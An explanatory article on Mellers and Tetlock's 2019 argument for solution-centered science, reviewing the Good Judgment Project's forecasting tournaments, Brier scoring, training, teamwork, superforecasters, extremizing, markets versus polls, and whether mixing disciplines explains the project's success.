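# Mellers and Tetlock on solution-centered science and probability estimates for policy makers

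## What did Mellers and Tetlock propose in 2019?

In "From discipline-centered rivalries to solution-centered science", published in *American Psychologist* in April 2019, the University of Pennsylvania psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock set out how researchers from different fields should work together to produce better probability estimates for policy makers. They based their argument on their experience leading the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the U.S. intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. In a forecasting tournament, people, teams or algorithms give probabilities for the same future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known.

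Policy makers need such estimates because many of the events they worry about happen once or not at all. Counting past deaths is enough to work out an American's annual risk of dying in a flood, about 1 in 8 million, but as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, nobody can calculate the risk of a war with North Korea this way. A probability for such an event expresses how strongly someone believes it will happen, given the evidence, and governments routinely act on such beliefs.

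Advisers mostly express these beliefs in words rather than numbers. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. In 1961 the U.S. joint chiefs of staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had roughly a 30% chance of succeeding, and they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The man who wrote their report later said he had meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it to mean something better. Mellers and colleagues suggest that a number might have prevented the blunder. That is possible, but the story rests on recollection, and nobody knows what Kennedy would have done if he had been told 30%.

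### The blame cycle

Vague wording also protects advisers from blame. In 2011, Tetlock and Mellers's *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* described the U.S. agencies as the ball in a game of "accountability ping-pong". Critics faulted them for failing to connect the dots after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for connecting too many when no weapons of mass destruction turned up in Iraq. An agency blamed for missing a threat lowers its threshold for issuing warnings, gets a reputation for false alarms, and raises the threshold again, which makes it more likely to miss the next threat.

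Mellers and Tetlock explained the trap with signal detection theory, which separates an observer's ability to tell two situations apart from the observer's willingness to raise an alarm. Suppose analysts have to distinguish unstable authoritarian regimes from stable ones. Some regimes give clear signs, but in many cases the evidence would look much the same either way, so an analyst can choose only which error to risk. An analyst who fears missing a collapse will predict many that never come, while an equally skilled colleague who fears false alarms will miss more of the real ones. Blame pushes analysts back and forth between these positions without making them better at telling the regimes apart. Real improvement would bring both more hits and fewer false alarms, which no rational faction should oppose. Mellers and Tetlock admitted that the curves they drew to illustrate this gain were speculative,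 since nobody knew how accurate the agencies were or how much they could improve.

Mellers and Tetlock proposed that the political parties first agree that judging agencies in hindsight was not working. Agencies would then collect numerical probabilities for well-defined events, score them, and use the scores to find out which of their hiring, training and management practices helped. Trainee analysts, for example, had to take courses in "structured analytical techniques" meant to reduce bias, although there was no evidence that the techniques worked as the courses assumed.

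Tetlock and Mellers took only one of the agencies' reasons for avoiding numbers seriously. The agencies argued that intelligence deals with unique events, to which no frequency applies, and that a single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 90%. Tetlock and Mellers replied that a large number of forecasts can be tested together. If an agency's analysts give an 80% chance to each of a hundred different events and only sixty happen, the analysts are overconfident, even if the events have little in common.

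Scores alone would not satisfy politicians who suspected the analysts of bias, so Mellers and Tetlock also proposed adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman devised for scientific disputes. Before seeing any data, the two sides agree on a test that could change their minds. For example, officials who think China's intentions are defensive might agree that unexpectedly aggressive naval behaviour would lower their confidence from 90% to 75%. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, report much enthusiasm for the method in principle. The 2011 paper had already warned that the method was hard to arrange even within psychology and might not work in politics.

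The first agency to publish its scores might reveal mistakes, lose to a prediction market, or find that its critics forecast better than its own staff. Tetlock and Mellers conceded that a director could reasonably decline, which is a serious weakness in a proposal addressed to directors. A research tournament partly avoids this problem because university teams can test the methods before any agency risks its reputation on them.

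### From rivalry to a shared problem

The 2011 paper was a proposal without data. By 2019 Mellers and Tetlock had four years of tournament results, and they turned to the habits of researchers. The rivalry in the article's title was mainly between psychologists and economists. According to the article, psychologists were initially ahead in identifying who forecasts well and in correcting biased judgment, while economists were ahead in designing simple markets that extract a signal from many noisy opinions. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), which Mellers and Tetlock co-wrote, traces the division to how the two fields measure belief. Psychologists ask people what they think, while economists prefer to infer it from what people do. Prediction markets, where the prices of traded contracts serve as probabilities, looked like a victory for the economists.

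A discipline-centered rivalry is a contest over whose method is right, and it can go on for a very long time if each side chooses the questions it tests its method on. Solution-centered science starts from a practical problem and takes methods from any field, judging them by how well they solve it. Mellers and Tetlock reported that their team did best when its members tried to get as much as possible out of their home fields but acknowledged the limits of those fields and welcomed help from outsiders. Psychologists and statisticians together eventually overtook the markets, and Mellers and Tetlock credited the win to a balance of collaboration and competition.

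Public scoring should encourage this sort of borrowing because a method's origin doesn't affect the score. A team of psychologists that rejects a useful formula out of loyalty to their own field will visibly fall behind a team that adopts it. Tetlock and colleagues had argued in 2014 that losers must either admit a mistake or play down the result, and that playing it down gets harder with each further defeat. That is plausible, but a researcher can always say that the score measures the wrong thing. The article's evidence for its thesis is also limited to one team's history as told by its leaders, and that team may have won for reasons other than mixing disciplines.

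The article appeared in a special issue of ten articles in which multidisciplinary teams described their research and how they worked, a setting that encouraged that kind of account. In the introduction to the issue, *How psychologists help solve real-world problems in multidisciplinary research teams*, Proctor and Vu (2019) observed that real-world problems do not stay inside one discipline. They found that the projects involved most areas of psychology, and they thought psychologists were well placed to collaborate with other specialists. They drew out the lessons the teams reported, discussed the tradeoffs of particular recommendations, and concluded that the benefits of such research far outweigh its challenges. Teams that have finished a project and been invited to write about it are likely to agree, and the issue includes no failed collaborations or single-discipline teams working on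 the same problems for comparison.

Two years earlier, the sociologist Duncan Watts had argued for what he called solution-oriented social science, starting from a different complaint, that social science has too many theories of the same thing. He compared a 1978 model of collective behaviour by Mark Granovetter with a 1992 model by the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. Both try to explain how small shocks set off fads and riots, and researchers have cited each of them thousands of times. Yet if either model's assumptions are true, the other model is false, and hardly anyone had noticed in more than twenty years. Watts doubted that more data would help, because universities train researchers in one framework and reward them for applying it, not for reconciling it with a competitor. He thought a practical problem would force researchers to reconcile their theories, because the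 solution has to work. He recommended problems of middling difficulty whose solutions an outsider could check. One example he hoped to follow was the contest in machine translation, where researchers share data, a task and a measure of success.

ACE, the intelligence community's tournament program, fits that description well. But Watts wanted practical problems chiefly to make theory more coherent, and he noted that predictive accuracy may satisfy AI researchers, while social scientists also want to know causes. Mellers and Tetlock's goal was the better estimate itself, which a team can reach by mixing methods whose underlying theories still contradict each other. Tetlock and colleagues conceded something close to this when they warned against assuming that tournament winners contribute most to knowledge. They credited the other teams with several discoveries, including a way to tell forecasters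 who contribute to a group from those who free ride.

The same logic works outside forecasting. Wharton's *Barbara Mellers* page lists a 2021 "megastudy" she co-wrote with Katherine Milkman and many others. Thirty scientists, working in small teams, designed 54 programmes to get people to exercise. The researchers tested the programmes on 61,293 members of one American gym chain and counted weekly visits. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased visits. Impartial judges had failed to predict which ones would do best, so without the common test there would have been little basis for choosing among them.

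### How a tournament works

A tournament begins with a question that somebody can settle later without argument, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. In their 2011 paper, Tetlock and Mellers proposed that a genuine clairvoyant should be able to answer a good question without asking what it meant. "Will Syria become unstable?" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "unstable" meant. Forecasters then give a probability, such as a 40% chance that Assad goes, and may change it as news arrives until the question closes. The organisers record the outcome and score the forecasts. They compare people or methods only over many questions, because a careless forecaster might do well on one by luck.

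ACE, short for Aggregative Contingent Estimation, was a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the U.S. intelligence agencies. It owed something to a study Tetlock published in 2005, which caught IARPA's attention, according to The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). Tetlock had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. He and his colleagues later observed that the study had no public winners or losers, because he had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part, and that it gave them little incentive to do their best. ACE was meant to find out how good forecasts could become.

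Mellers told the magazine Luckbox, in *The Superforecasters*, that she and Tetlock, who are married, decided in the summer of 2009 to apply for an IARPA contract because they wanted to work on a project together. IARPA took three or four months to accept, and by then they were leaving the University of California, Berkeley, for the University of Pennsylvania. The team therefore started on both campuses, with five or ten people at Berkeley under Don Moore, who studies overconfidence, and 20 or 25 at Pennsylvania. Groups from Rice University, the Hebrew University and elsewhere joined later. A description of the Good Judgment Project from the time of the IARPA tournament lists experts in psychology, economics, statistics, computer science and interface design.

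Five university-led teams entered in 2011. Each could recruit, train and experiment freely, but had to submit forecasts to IARPA at 9 a.m. every day. Most questions were about events more than a month but less than a year ahead, and IARPA chose them so that a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. That range excludes near-certainties, on which everyone scores well, and the rare catastrophes that may worry governments most. Over the four years, thousands of volunteers gave the Good Judgment Project more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions. The five teams competed against each other for only the first two years. Luckbox reports that IARPA then stopped funding every team except the Good Judgment Project, which went on to compete against control groups, intelligence analysts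 and preset benchmarks.

An Economist article that Tetlock co-wrote, reposted as The Economist's *The Good Judgment Project*, says a reliable tournament requires all participants to make the same forecasts in the same timeframes. ACE was less strict, letting volunteers choose their questions and answer at any time while a question was open. The Mack Institute's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* summarises a 2024 critique centred on this feature. Somebody who picks easy questions, or waits until the answer is almost clear, will get a better raw score without being more skilled.

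### The Brier score

ACE measured accuracy with the Brier score, which has appeared in the meteorological literature since 1950. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability stated for each possible outcome and its actual value, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score, and 2 is the worst possible.

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance of happening also gives it a 20% chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. If it does not, the score is (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28. A forecast of 50% scores 0.50 either way. Some publications count only one of the two squares for a yes-or-no question, which halves every score. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues writes out both squares for a 60% forecast but prints the totals as 0.16 and 0.36 instead of 0.32 and 0.72. Comparing scores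 between papers therefore requires checking which scale each one uses.

ACE averaged the scores over days as well as questions, which rewards early updating. If a forecaster stays at 50% for the first half of the time a question is open, moves to 80% for the second half, and the event occurs, the average score is 0.29. If the forecaster had moved to 80% on the first day, the average would have been 0.08.

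The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The score will be 2(1 − q)² with probability p and 2q² with probability 1 − p, so the forecaster should expect

2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q² = 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.42 when reporting 70%, and 0.50 when lowering the report to 50% or raising it to 90%. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, exaggeration would be rewarded, because the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. The proof assumes that the forecaster wants a low average score. A forecaster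 who cares only about finishing first may still gain from a few bold exaggerations.

The score rewards two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given 80% happen about 80% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. If half of 100 questions turn out yes, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of 0.50, but her forecasts don't show a policy maker which events are more likely. Another forecaster says 80% on fifty questions, of which forty come true, and 20% on the other fifty, of which ten come true. She is just as well calibrated, and her better discrimination lowers her average score to 0.32.

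The Brier score also treats errors in the two directions alike. A forecast of 20% for something that happens gets the same penalty as a forecast of 80% for something that does not. In their 2011 paper, Tetlock and Mellers considered this a strength, because an analyst who exaggerates a threat to get attention will get a worse score. Politicians do not weigh the errors equally, and few would want to say publicly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one radiological attack on an American city. Tetlock and Mellers proposed in the same paper that agencies keep scoring their analysts neutrally and offer their overseers a choice of scores with different weights on the two errors, leaving elected officials to defend the weights they preferred.

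## What did each discipline contribute, and how much did accuracy improve?

The Good Judgment Project used the Brier score to evaluate its own methods as well as its rivals. It had thousands of volunteers, so it could randomly assign them to different ways of working and compare their scores. Psychologists designed most of these experiments, and statisticians worked out how to combine the answers. Political science contributed less, mainly to the questions, some of the training and the study of how teams talk.

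### Training and teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments of the first two years, which covered 199 questions. Every volunteer had at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, one for each combination of three levels of training and three ways of working.

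Some forecasters got no training, while others took a module of about 45 minutes. One version taught them to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. The other taught them probabilistic reasoning, including how to start from how often similar events have happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Some forecasters then worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and the rest joined online teams of up to 25, where they could share news and criticise each other's reasoning.

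Both modules helped, but the one on probabilistic reasoning helped more. Team members were more accurate than people who could only see the crowd's forecasts, who were more accurate than people working alone. This result was not guaranteed, because a crowd's errors cancel out when its members err independently, and discussion might have led them all to the same mistake.

In the second year the researchers kept only the probability training and the teams, which now had at most 15 members, and repeated the experiment with new questions. These were the average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question:

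| Second-year group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.39 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.36 |
| Untrained, in teams | 0.32 |
| Trained, in teams | 0.28 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.19 |

Training alone cut the score by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. These are raw averages, and volunteers chose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues ran their main tests on scores that compare people answering the same question. The benefits held up, even after the researchers allowed for how early and how often people forecast. In the first week of a question, however, trained team members scored slightly worse than untrained ones (0.40 against 0.38). Teamwork also included extra instruction in how to explain and criticise forecasts.

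The project tested the training in all four years. Among people working alone, those with probability training scored 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than those without it, a large gain for a module that never took more than an hour. Some of the gain came from lower overconfidence. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people and found overconfidence of only 3%, which fell to 1% among trained people in teams. However, when forecasters in the first two years said 100% early in the life of a question, they were right only about 70% of the time.

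### Who forecasts well

People in the same group still differed a good deal. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 forecasters who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. These forecasters scored 0.30 on average, compared with the 0.53 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

Scores on a test of pattern recognition correlated with accuracy at 0.23, and scores on tests of political knowledge at about 0.2. Actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view, correlated at only 0.10. Belonging to a team correlated at 0.30. The best predictor was how often people updated their forecasts, at 0.49. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together accounted for about 10% of the variation in accuracy. Adding training, teamwork,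 updating and time spent thinking raised this to about 41%, though this would be lower in a new sample.

Updating is clearly worth doing, but its correlation of 0.49 with accuracy overstates how well it identifies people with good judgment. Someone who returns to a question a month later knows more about it and will score better without being more skilled. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the link with updating disappeared, while the links with the traits, training and teamwork remained strong.

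The same data show that accuracy persists. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had answered about 15 questions each. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the remaining questions. Some of that gap must come from working conditions, since the better group presumably included more people with training or teammates, who mostly kept those advantages.

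### Superforecasters and the luck of winning

At the end of the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, in five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters. In the second year they answered more questions than ordinary teams and made more predictions per question, averaging 7.8 compared with 1.6. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that they were also more likely than other forecasters to share news and ask their teammates questions. If luck had put them at the top, they should have slipped back towards the average, but they did not in either of the next two years, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015).

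*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a tournament identifies its best forecasters. Aldous simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The best contestant knew the true probability of every event, and the others were off by steadily larger amounts, up to 30 percentage points. The most accurate contestants never won, and the typical winner ranked around 100th in true accuracy.

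To see why, suppose that all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets the same score whatever happens. A worse forecaster says 40% or 60% at random. This worsens the score slightly on average, but the errors may happen to lean towards the actual outcomes, which gives this forecaster about a 15% chance of beating the perfect one. Among hundreds of such contestants, some will be very lucky. The best forecasters cannot be lucky in this way because they all give nearly the same forecasts.

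The paradox weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. In simulations with errors of 15 to 45 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, though winners still came from further down the ranking than one might expect. Aldous also assumed that contestants err independently, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which leaves less room for a lucky outlier. He offered the model as a reason to examine how the project chose its superforecasters, not as proof that it chose badly.

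The later scores partly address this worry. Luck on one year's questions does not carry over to the next year's, so a group chosen by luck alone would have fallen back toward the average. But the superforecasters also got a new title and a new environment, which could have hidden some decline. Some decline was likely, since any group chosen for its high scores will include some people who were lucky.

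Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, separated the effect of elite teams from the talent of their members by comparing people who had just made the cutoff for an elite team with people who had just missed it. The two groups had almost the same first-year scores, so any gap in the second year should come from the invitation. Those invited did better by about 0.27 standard deviations, even with those who declined included. Talent alone therefore did not explain the elite teams' performance. The comparison cannot distinguish the effects of better teammates, the training that all elite teams received, and the pride of being chosen. It also applies only to people near the cutoff, so it does not show what an elite team would do for an average forecaster.

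### Combining the forecasts

A crowd of forecasters gives a policy maker hundreds of different probabilities, and the obvious way to combine them is to take the average. The project's statisticians improved on this by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate or had put in more effort. They then usually pushed the combined probability away from 50%, a step called extremizing. If p is the combined probability, the adjusted one is

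p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

When a is 1, nothing changes. When a is 2, a combined forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

Moving the group's answer to a number that nobody gave can be justified when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three people start out thinking that an event is as likely as not. Each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that alone justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds together and get 343 to 27, or a probability of about 93%. The average of the three forecasts is still 70%, because each person has sensibly allowed for not knowing what the others know. Setting a to 3 in the formula turns that 70% into 93%.

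If all three had read the same newspaper article, 70% would be the right answer and a should be 1. Real crowds share some of their evidence but not all of it, so the statisticians estimated a from past questions. Teams that have shared their evidence should need less extremizing than people working alone.

Extremizing does harm when the crowd knows less than the formula assumes. If a kind of event happens 70% of the time, three forecasters who all say 70% may have found no evidence at all, and combining their forecasts into 93% would be a mistake. Moving from 70% to 84% lowers the expected Brier score, which is an improvement, only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If they happen 70% of the time, the move raises the expected score from 0.42 to about 0.46. Extremizing also makes the forecast worse whenever the crowd is on the wrong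 side of 50%. If the crowd is overconfident, the best value of a is below 1, which pulls the forecast back towards the middle.

In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues report that the project's best formula beat the other methods the project tried in each of the four years. Almost a million combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. The formula's scores were up to 60% better than the simple average of forecasts from a control group. That is the largest gain the project reports, but it is a maximum, and it may reflect better forecasters as well as a better formula.

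### Polls and markets

The economists' alternative was a prediction market, where someone who thinks an event is more likely than the price implies can buy the contract, which pushes the price up. In the project's own system, which it called a prediction poll, forecasters state their probabilities directly and receive Brier scores, and a formula combines their forecasts.

In 2017 Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, published a comparison of prediction markets and polls on 261 events from the tournament's second and third years. They had randomly assigned people to one method or the other. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls, but team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers had weighted and extremized the forecasts. The answer to the old dispute between psychologists and economists therefore depended on the statistical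 methods used to combine the poll forecasts. Dana and colleagues later asked traders to state a probability before each trade. These stated probabilities, suitably combined, were at least as accurate as market prices. Combining them with prices was more accurate than using prices alone, which means that prices did not fully reflect what the traders knew.

In 2024, Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and Tetlock again compared markets with team polls, using both large ordinary crowds and small elite ones. According to the abstract on Wharton's page for Mellers, the small elite crowds were more accurate than the larger ones, while markets and polls were statistically tied. The two systems were also equally good at identifying elite forecasters. An organisation setting up a forecasting system should probably worry more about whom to ask than about whether to use a market or a poll, although a statistical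 tie does not prove that the two are equally accurate.

Market design still made some difference. Markets with an automated trader that always quoted a price were more accurate than those where people had to find each other to trade, especially on questions with little trading. This is useful for governments, whose more obscure questions may attract few traders.

### Questions and political knowledge

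Forecasting first required political expertise to turn broad concerns into questions with definite answers. The research teams had to accept IARPA's questions as written. One was whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, defined as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Others were conditional. For example, forecasters had to estimate how likely North Korea was to test a nuclear weapon both if the United Nations added names to a sanctions list and if it did not.

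Even a precise question can measure the wrong thing. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such confrontations occurred in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman, caught working illegally in South Korean waters, fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The question was presumably meant to gauge the danger of a clash between states, but a fishing dispute happened to fit its wording, and the forecasters' scores suffered.

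In the third year the project added ideas from political science to the training. The existing probability lessons, known as CHAMPS, covered comparison classes, hunting for information, adjusting forecasts, mathematical models, post-mortems and selecting questions. The new political lessons, known as KNOW, taught forecasters to know the power players, the norms of institutions, other perspectives, and wildcards. In the fourth year trained forecasters could explain a forecast by ticking which of the ten principles they had used. Those who ticked comparison classes tended to be more accurate. The political principles showed no such benefit, and forecasts explained by "other perspectives" were less accurate than average.

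This is weak evidence against KNOW because the project never randomly assigned people to versions of CHAMPS with and without it, and because forecasters may turn to other perspectives when a question is hard. There is also no good evidence that KNOW helped. Tests of the 743 forecasters showed that those who knew more political facts tended to be more accurate, but a short lesson in how to think about politics may not supply that knowledge.

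Horowitz and colleagues took up a question that political scientists have argued over since the 1970s, when the psychologist Irving Janis blamed foreign-policy disasters on groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to agree too soon. They used data on 982 people from the second and third years, and analyzed team members' messages with a statistical method that groups words into topics when they tend to appear together. More cooperative teams were more accurate, and so were teams that talked more explicitly about probabilities. Earlier, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues had found that team members who posted more comments also forecast better.

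Nobody assigned teams to be cooperative, so good forecasters may just enjoy talking to each other. The setting also favoured teamwork. Members mostly used pseudonyms, had no appointed leader, could see who had been right before, and could each enter a different forecast from the rest of the team. The results show that groupthink is avoidable, but they aren't evidence that officials avoid it, because a government committee usually has none of these protections.

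### How much precision is worth keeping

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, worked with Mellers, Tetlock and others to test whether forecasts lose accuracy when analysts use a few verbal categories instead of numbers. U.S. intelligence agencies use a scale of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certainly", each standing for a range of probabilities. Friedman and his colleagues took more than 750,000 forecasts by over 1,700 people, rounded each one to the middle of its category, and scored them again. Rounding would have made no difference if the finer distinctions had been guesswork.

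Mellers and colleagues report that rounding forecasts to seven categories of unequal width, like those on the official scale, raised the average Brier score, a measure of error, by only 0.5% for untrained people working alone and 0.8% for trained teams. Superforecasters, whose forecasts are the most valuable, lost the most accuracy. Their average score rose by 6.1% with the unequal categories and by 10.4% with seven equal ones. The typical superforecaster lost less than the average suggests, with a median increase of 1.7% on the unequal scale.

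The test probably understates how much accuracy is lost by using words, because it assumes that everyone reads "likely" as the same number. Forecasters who made finer distinctions tended to have more experience, to have had probability training and to update their forecasts more often. Education and numeracy made no difference, which suggests that precision is partly a skill people can learn. The researchers rounded numbers that forecasters had already chosen, so they did not test whether analysts who now think in phrases would become more accurate if their managers made them use numbers.

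### Bias, information and noise

In 2021 Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers published a model in which forecasters can improve by reducing bias, gaining information or reducing noise. A lower Brier score alone does not show which of these changed. Bias is a consistent tendency to put probabilities too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecaster's judgment that varies with the outcome. Noise is the part that varies for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as mood or the order in which the forecaster read the news.

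The model estimates information, noise and bias by comparing forecasts for events that happened with forecasts for events that did not. Forecasters have information if the two sets are far apart. Their forecasts are noisy if they scatter widely within each set, and biased if they are too high or too low overall.

Satopää and colleagues found that lower noise explained more of the superforecasters' advantage than lower bias or better information did. Noise reduction also contributed consistently to the gains from training and teamwork. This is surprising because the project designed its training largely to correct biases and its teams to share information. Habits such as starting from a comparison class may help mainly by giving forecasters the same sensible starting point each time.

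The model counts only a consistent lean in one direction as bias, so what it labels "noise" can include errors that a psychologist would call biases. For example, a forecaster may be too optimistic about elections and too pessimistic about wars, and these errors may cancel out on average. An intervention that makes each person less noisy may improve the crowd's forecast less than it improves the individual's, because averaging many independent forecasts already removes much of their noise.

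## Did combining disciplines cause the improvement?

Mellers and Tetlock make two claims in their case for solution-centered science. The first is that particular methods, such as probability training and teamwork, make forecasts more accurate. The Good Judgment Project's experiments, which randomly assigned volunteers, support this claim. The second is that researchers from several disciplines who work together will find better methods than researchers from one. The project did not test this claim, because it did not randomly assign its researchers and there was no similar project staffed only by psychologists to compare it with.

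The training and the extremizing formula are public, so an agency can adopt them without hiring anyone from another field. But if it takes mixed teams to produce such methods, the agency would have to organise its research differently to develop more of them.

### The margin over the other teams

The second claim rests mainly on the size of the project's win. IARPA's benchmark was the unweighted average of a crowd's forecasts. According to Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, the agency considered a 20% improvement on this average ambitious for the first year, and it set targets of 30%, 40% and 50% for the next three. If the crowd scored 0.40, for example, the final target would be 0.20. The project passed the fourth-year target in its first year and every later year, and the other teams did not. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, puts the project's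 lead over its university competitors at 30% to 70%.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for a lead that large, but many other explanations remain. The five teams differed in how they recruited volunteers, how they spent their money and who managed them, as well as in their researchers' disciplines. Five results are too few to separate the effects of all these differences. Even if mixing disciplines had no effect, the most mixed of five otherwise equal teams would have had a one in five chance of winning. The rivals also drew on more than one discipline. George Mason University's team, for instance, included the economist Robin Hanson and engineers who worked on probabilistic models.

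Tetlock blamed the other teams' losses on mismanagement rather than a lack of the right research expertise, and said of his own side, "We had a way better project manager." He also thought his earlier work on expert judgment had given the project a reputation that attracted better forecasters, though he did not consider this the biggest factor. As the winner, he is not a neutral judge of why the others lost. Still, he gave interdisciplinary research less credit here than he and Mellers did in 2019, so he was not simply defending a favourite theory. The two explanations may also overlap, since a mixed team probably needs a good manager more than a team of people with the same training does.

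Public scoring may well have pushed researchers to borrow from other fields, but all five teams faced the same pressure, so it cannot explain why one of them won.

The contributions of different disciplines can also overlap. Tetlock said that extremizing often made the combined forecasts of ordinary volunteers almost as accurate as those of superforecasters, but did little for superforecasters, who had already shared what they knew. A team with good statisticians and ordinary volunteers could therefore come close to a team of superforecasters, and a team with both good statisticians and superforecasters would gain less than the sum of the two separate improvements.

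### Social scientists as forecasters

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), a study outside the project, compared research teams that mixed disciplines with teams that did not. The group, led by psychologist Igor Grossmann, ran two tournaments during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first, 86 teams received 39 months of American data on up to 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarization, and racial and gender bias. They forecast each measure they chose for every month from May 2020 to April 2021. Six months later, 120 teams, some of them new, used more data to forecast the remaining months.

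The organisers compared the first set of forecasts with those of 802 members of the public who had seen the same data. They also compared both sets with three simple models, which used the historical average, a random walk from recent values, or a straight-line trend. Overall, the social scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did significantly better on four of the 12 measures, though the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. They beat all three simple models on one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second.

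Interdisciplinary teams were more accurate than others, which seems to support Mellers and Tetlock, but the effect was negligible by the Collaborative's own standard, which required a factor to explain roughly 1% of the variation in accuracy. Only using simpler statistical methods and having competed in forecasting tournaments before met that standard. Teams with a member who had published on the topic also did slightly better, but teams' confidence in their own expertise made no difference. Together, all the team characteristics and strategies explained only about 4% of the variation that remained after allowing for the difficulty of each measure.

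Even the small advantage of mixed teams may not come from mixing disciplines. The scientists chose their own teammates and topics, and people who seek out colleagues in other fields may be better forecasters anyway. The choice of method had a clearer effect. In the first tournament, teams that built their forecasts on past data beat the public, while teams that relied on theory or intuition did not. A team of psychologists could learn to use past data without recruiting anyone from another field.

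These tournaments are only a partial test of the 2019 thesis. The teams forecast monthly levels of social trends rather than probabilities of events, and they did so during a pandemic that had disrupted many of those trends. They also made the forecasts themselves, whereas the researchers at the Good Judgment Project designed methods for thousands of other people to use. Mixing disciplines might help more with designing methods than with forecasting.

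### Adding computer science

IARPA later tested another combination in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which required teams to use automated models as well as people. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe the system they entered, SAGE, in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*. From April to November 2019, 547 people recruited online used SAGE to forecast 398 questions, ranging from elections to the price of gasoline in Nairobi. Another 538 people answered the same questions on a separate platform without charts or models. The best SAGE forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the control platform's best, at 0.3398.

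The models contributed very little to this gap. Benjamin and colleagues found that applying SAGE's formula for combining human forecasts to the control group's answers accounted for about 31% of the difference, while applying it to both groups' human forecasts accounted for 97%. The winning SAGE entry used the control group's forecasts as well as its own, so it drew on roughly twice as many people. Most of its advantage came from a better formula and a larger crowd.

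Some SAGE forecasters had seen the models' predictions, so the models may also have helped indirectly. On questions where the strongest model was available, the combined forecasts of people who could see model predictions were 6% better than those of people who could not. Adding the models' predictions directly to the combined forecast improved it by another 2% to 3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own. Seeing predictions helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, who may have found it harder to judge when a model was wrong.

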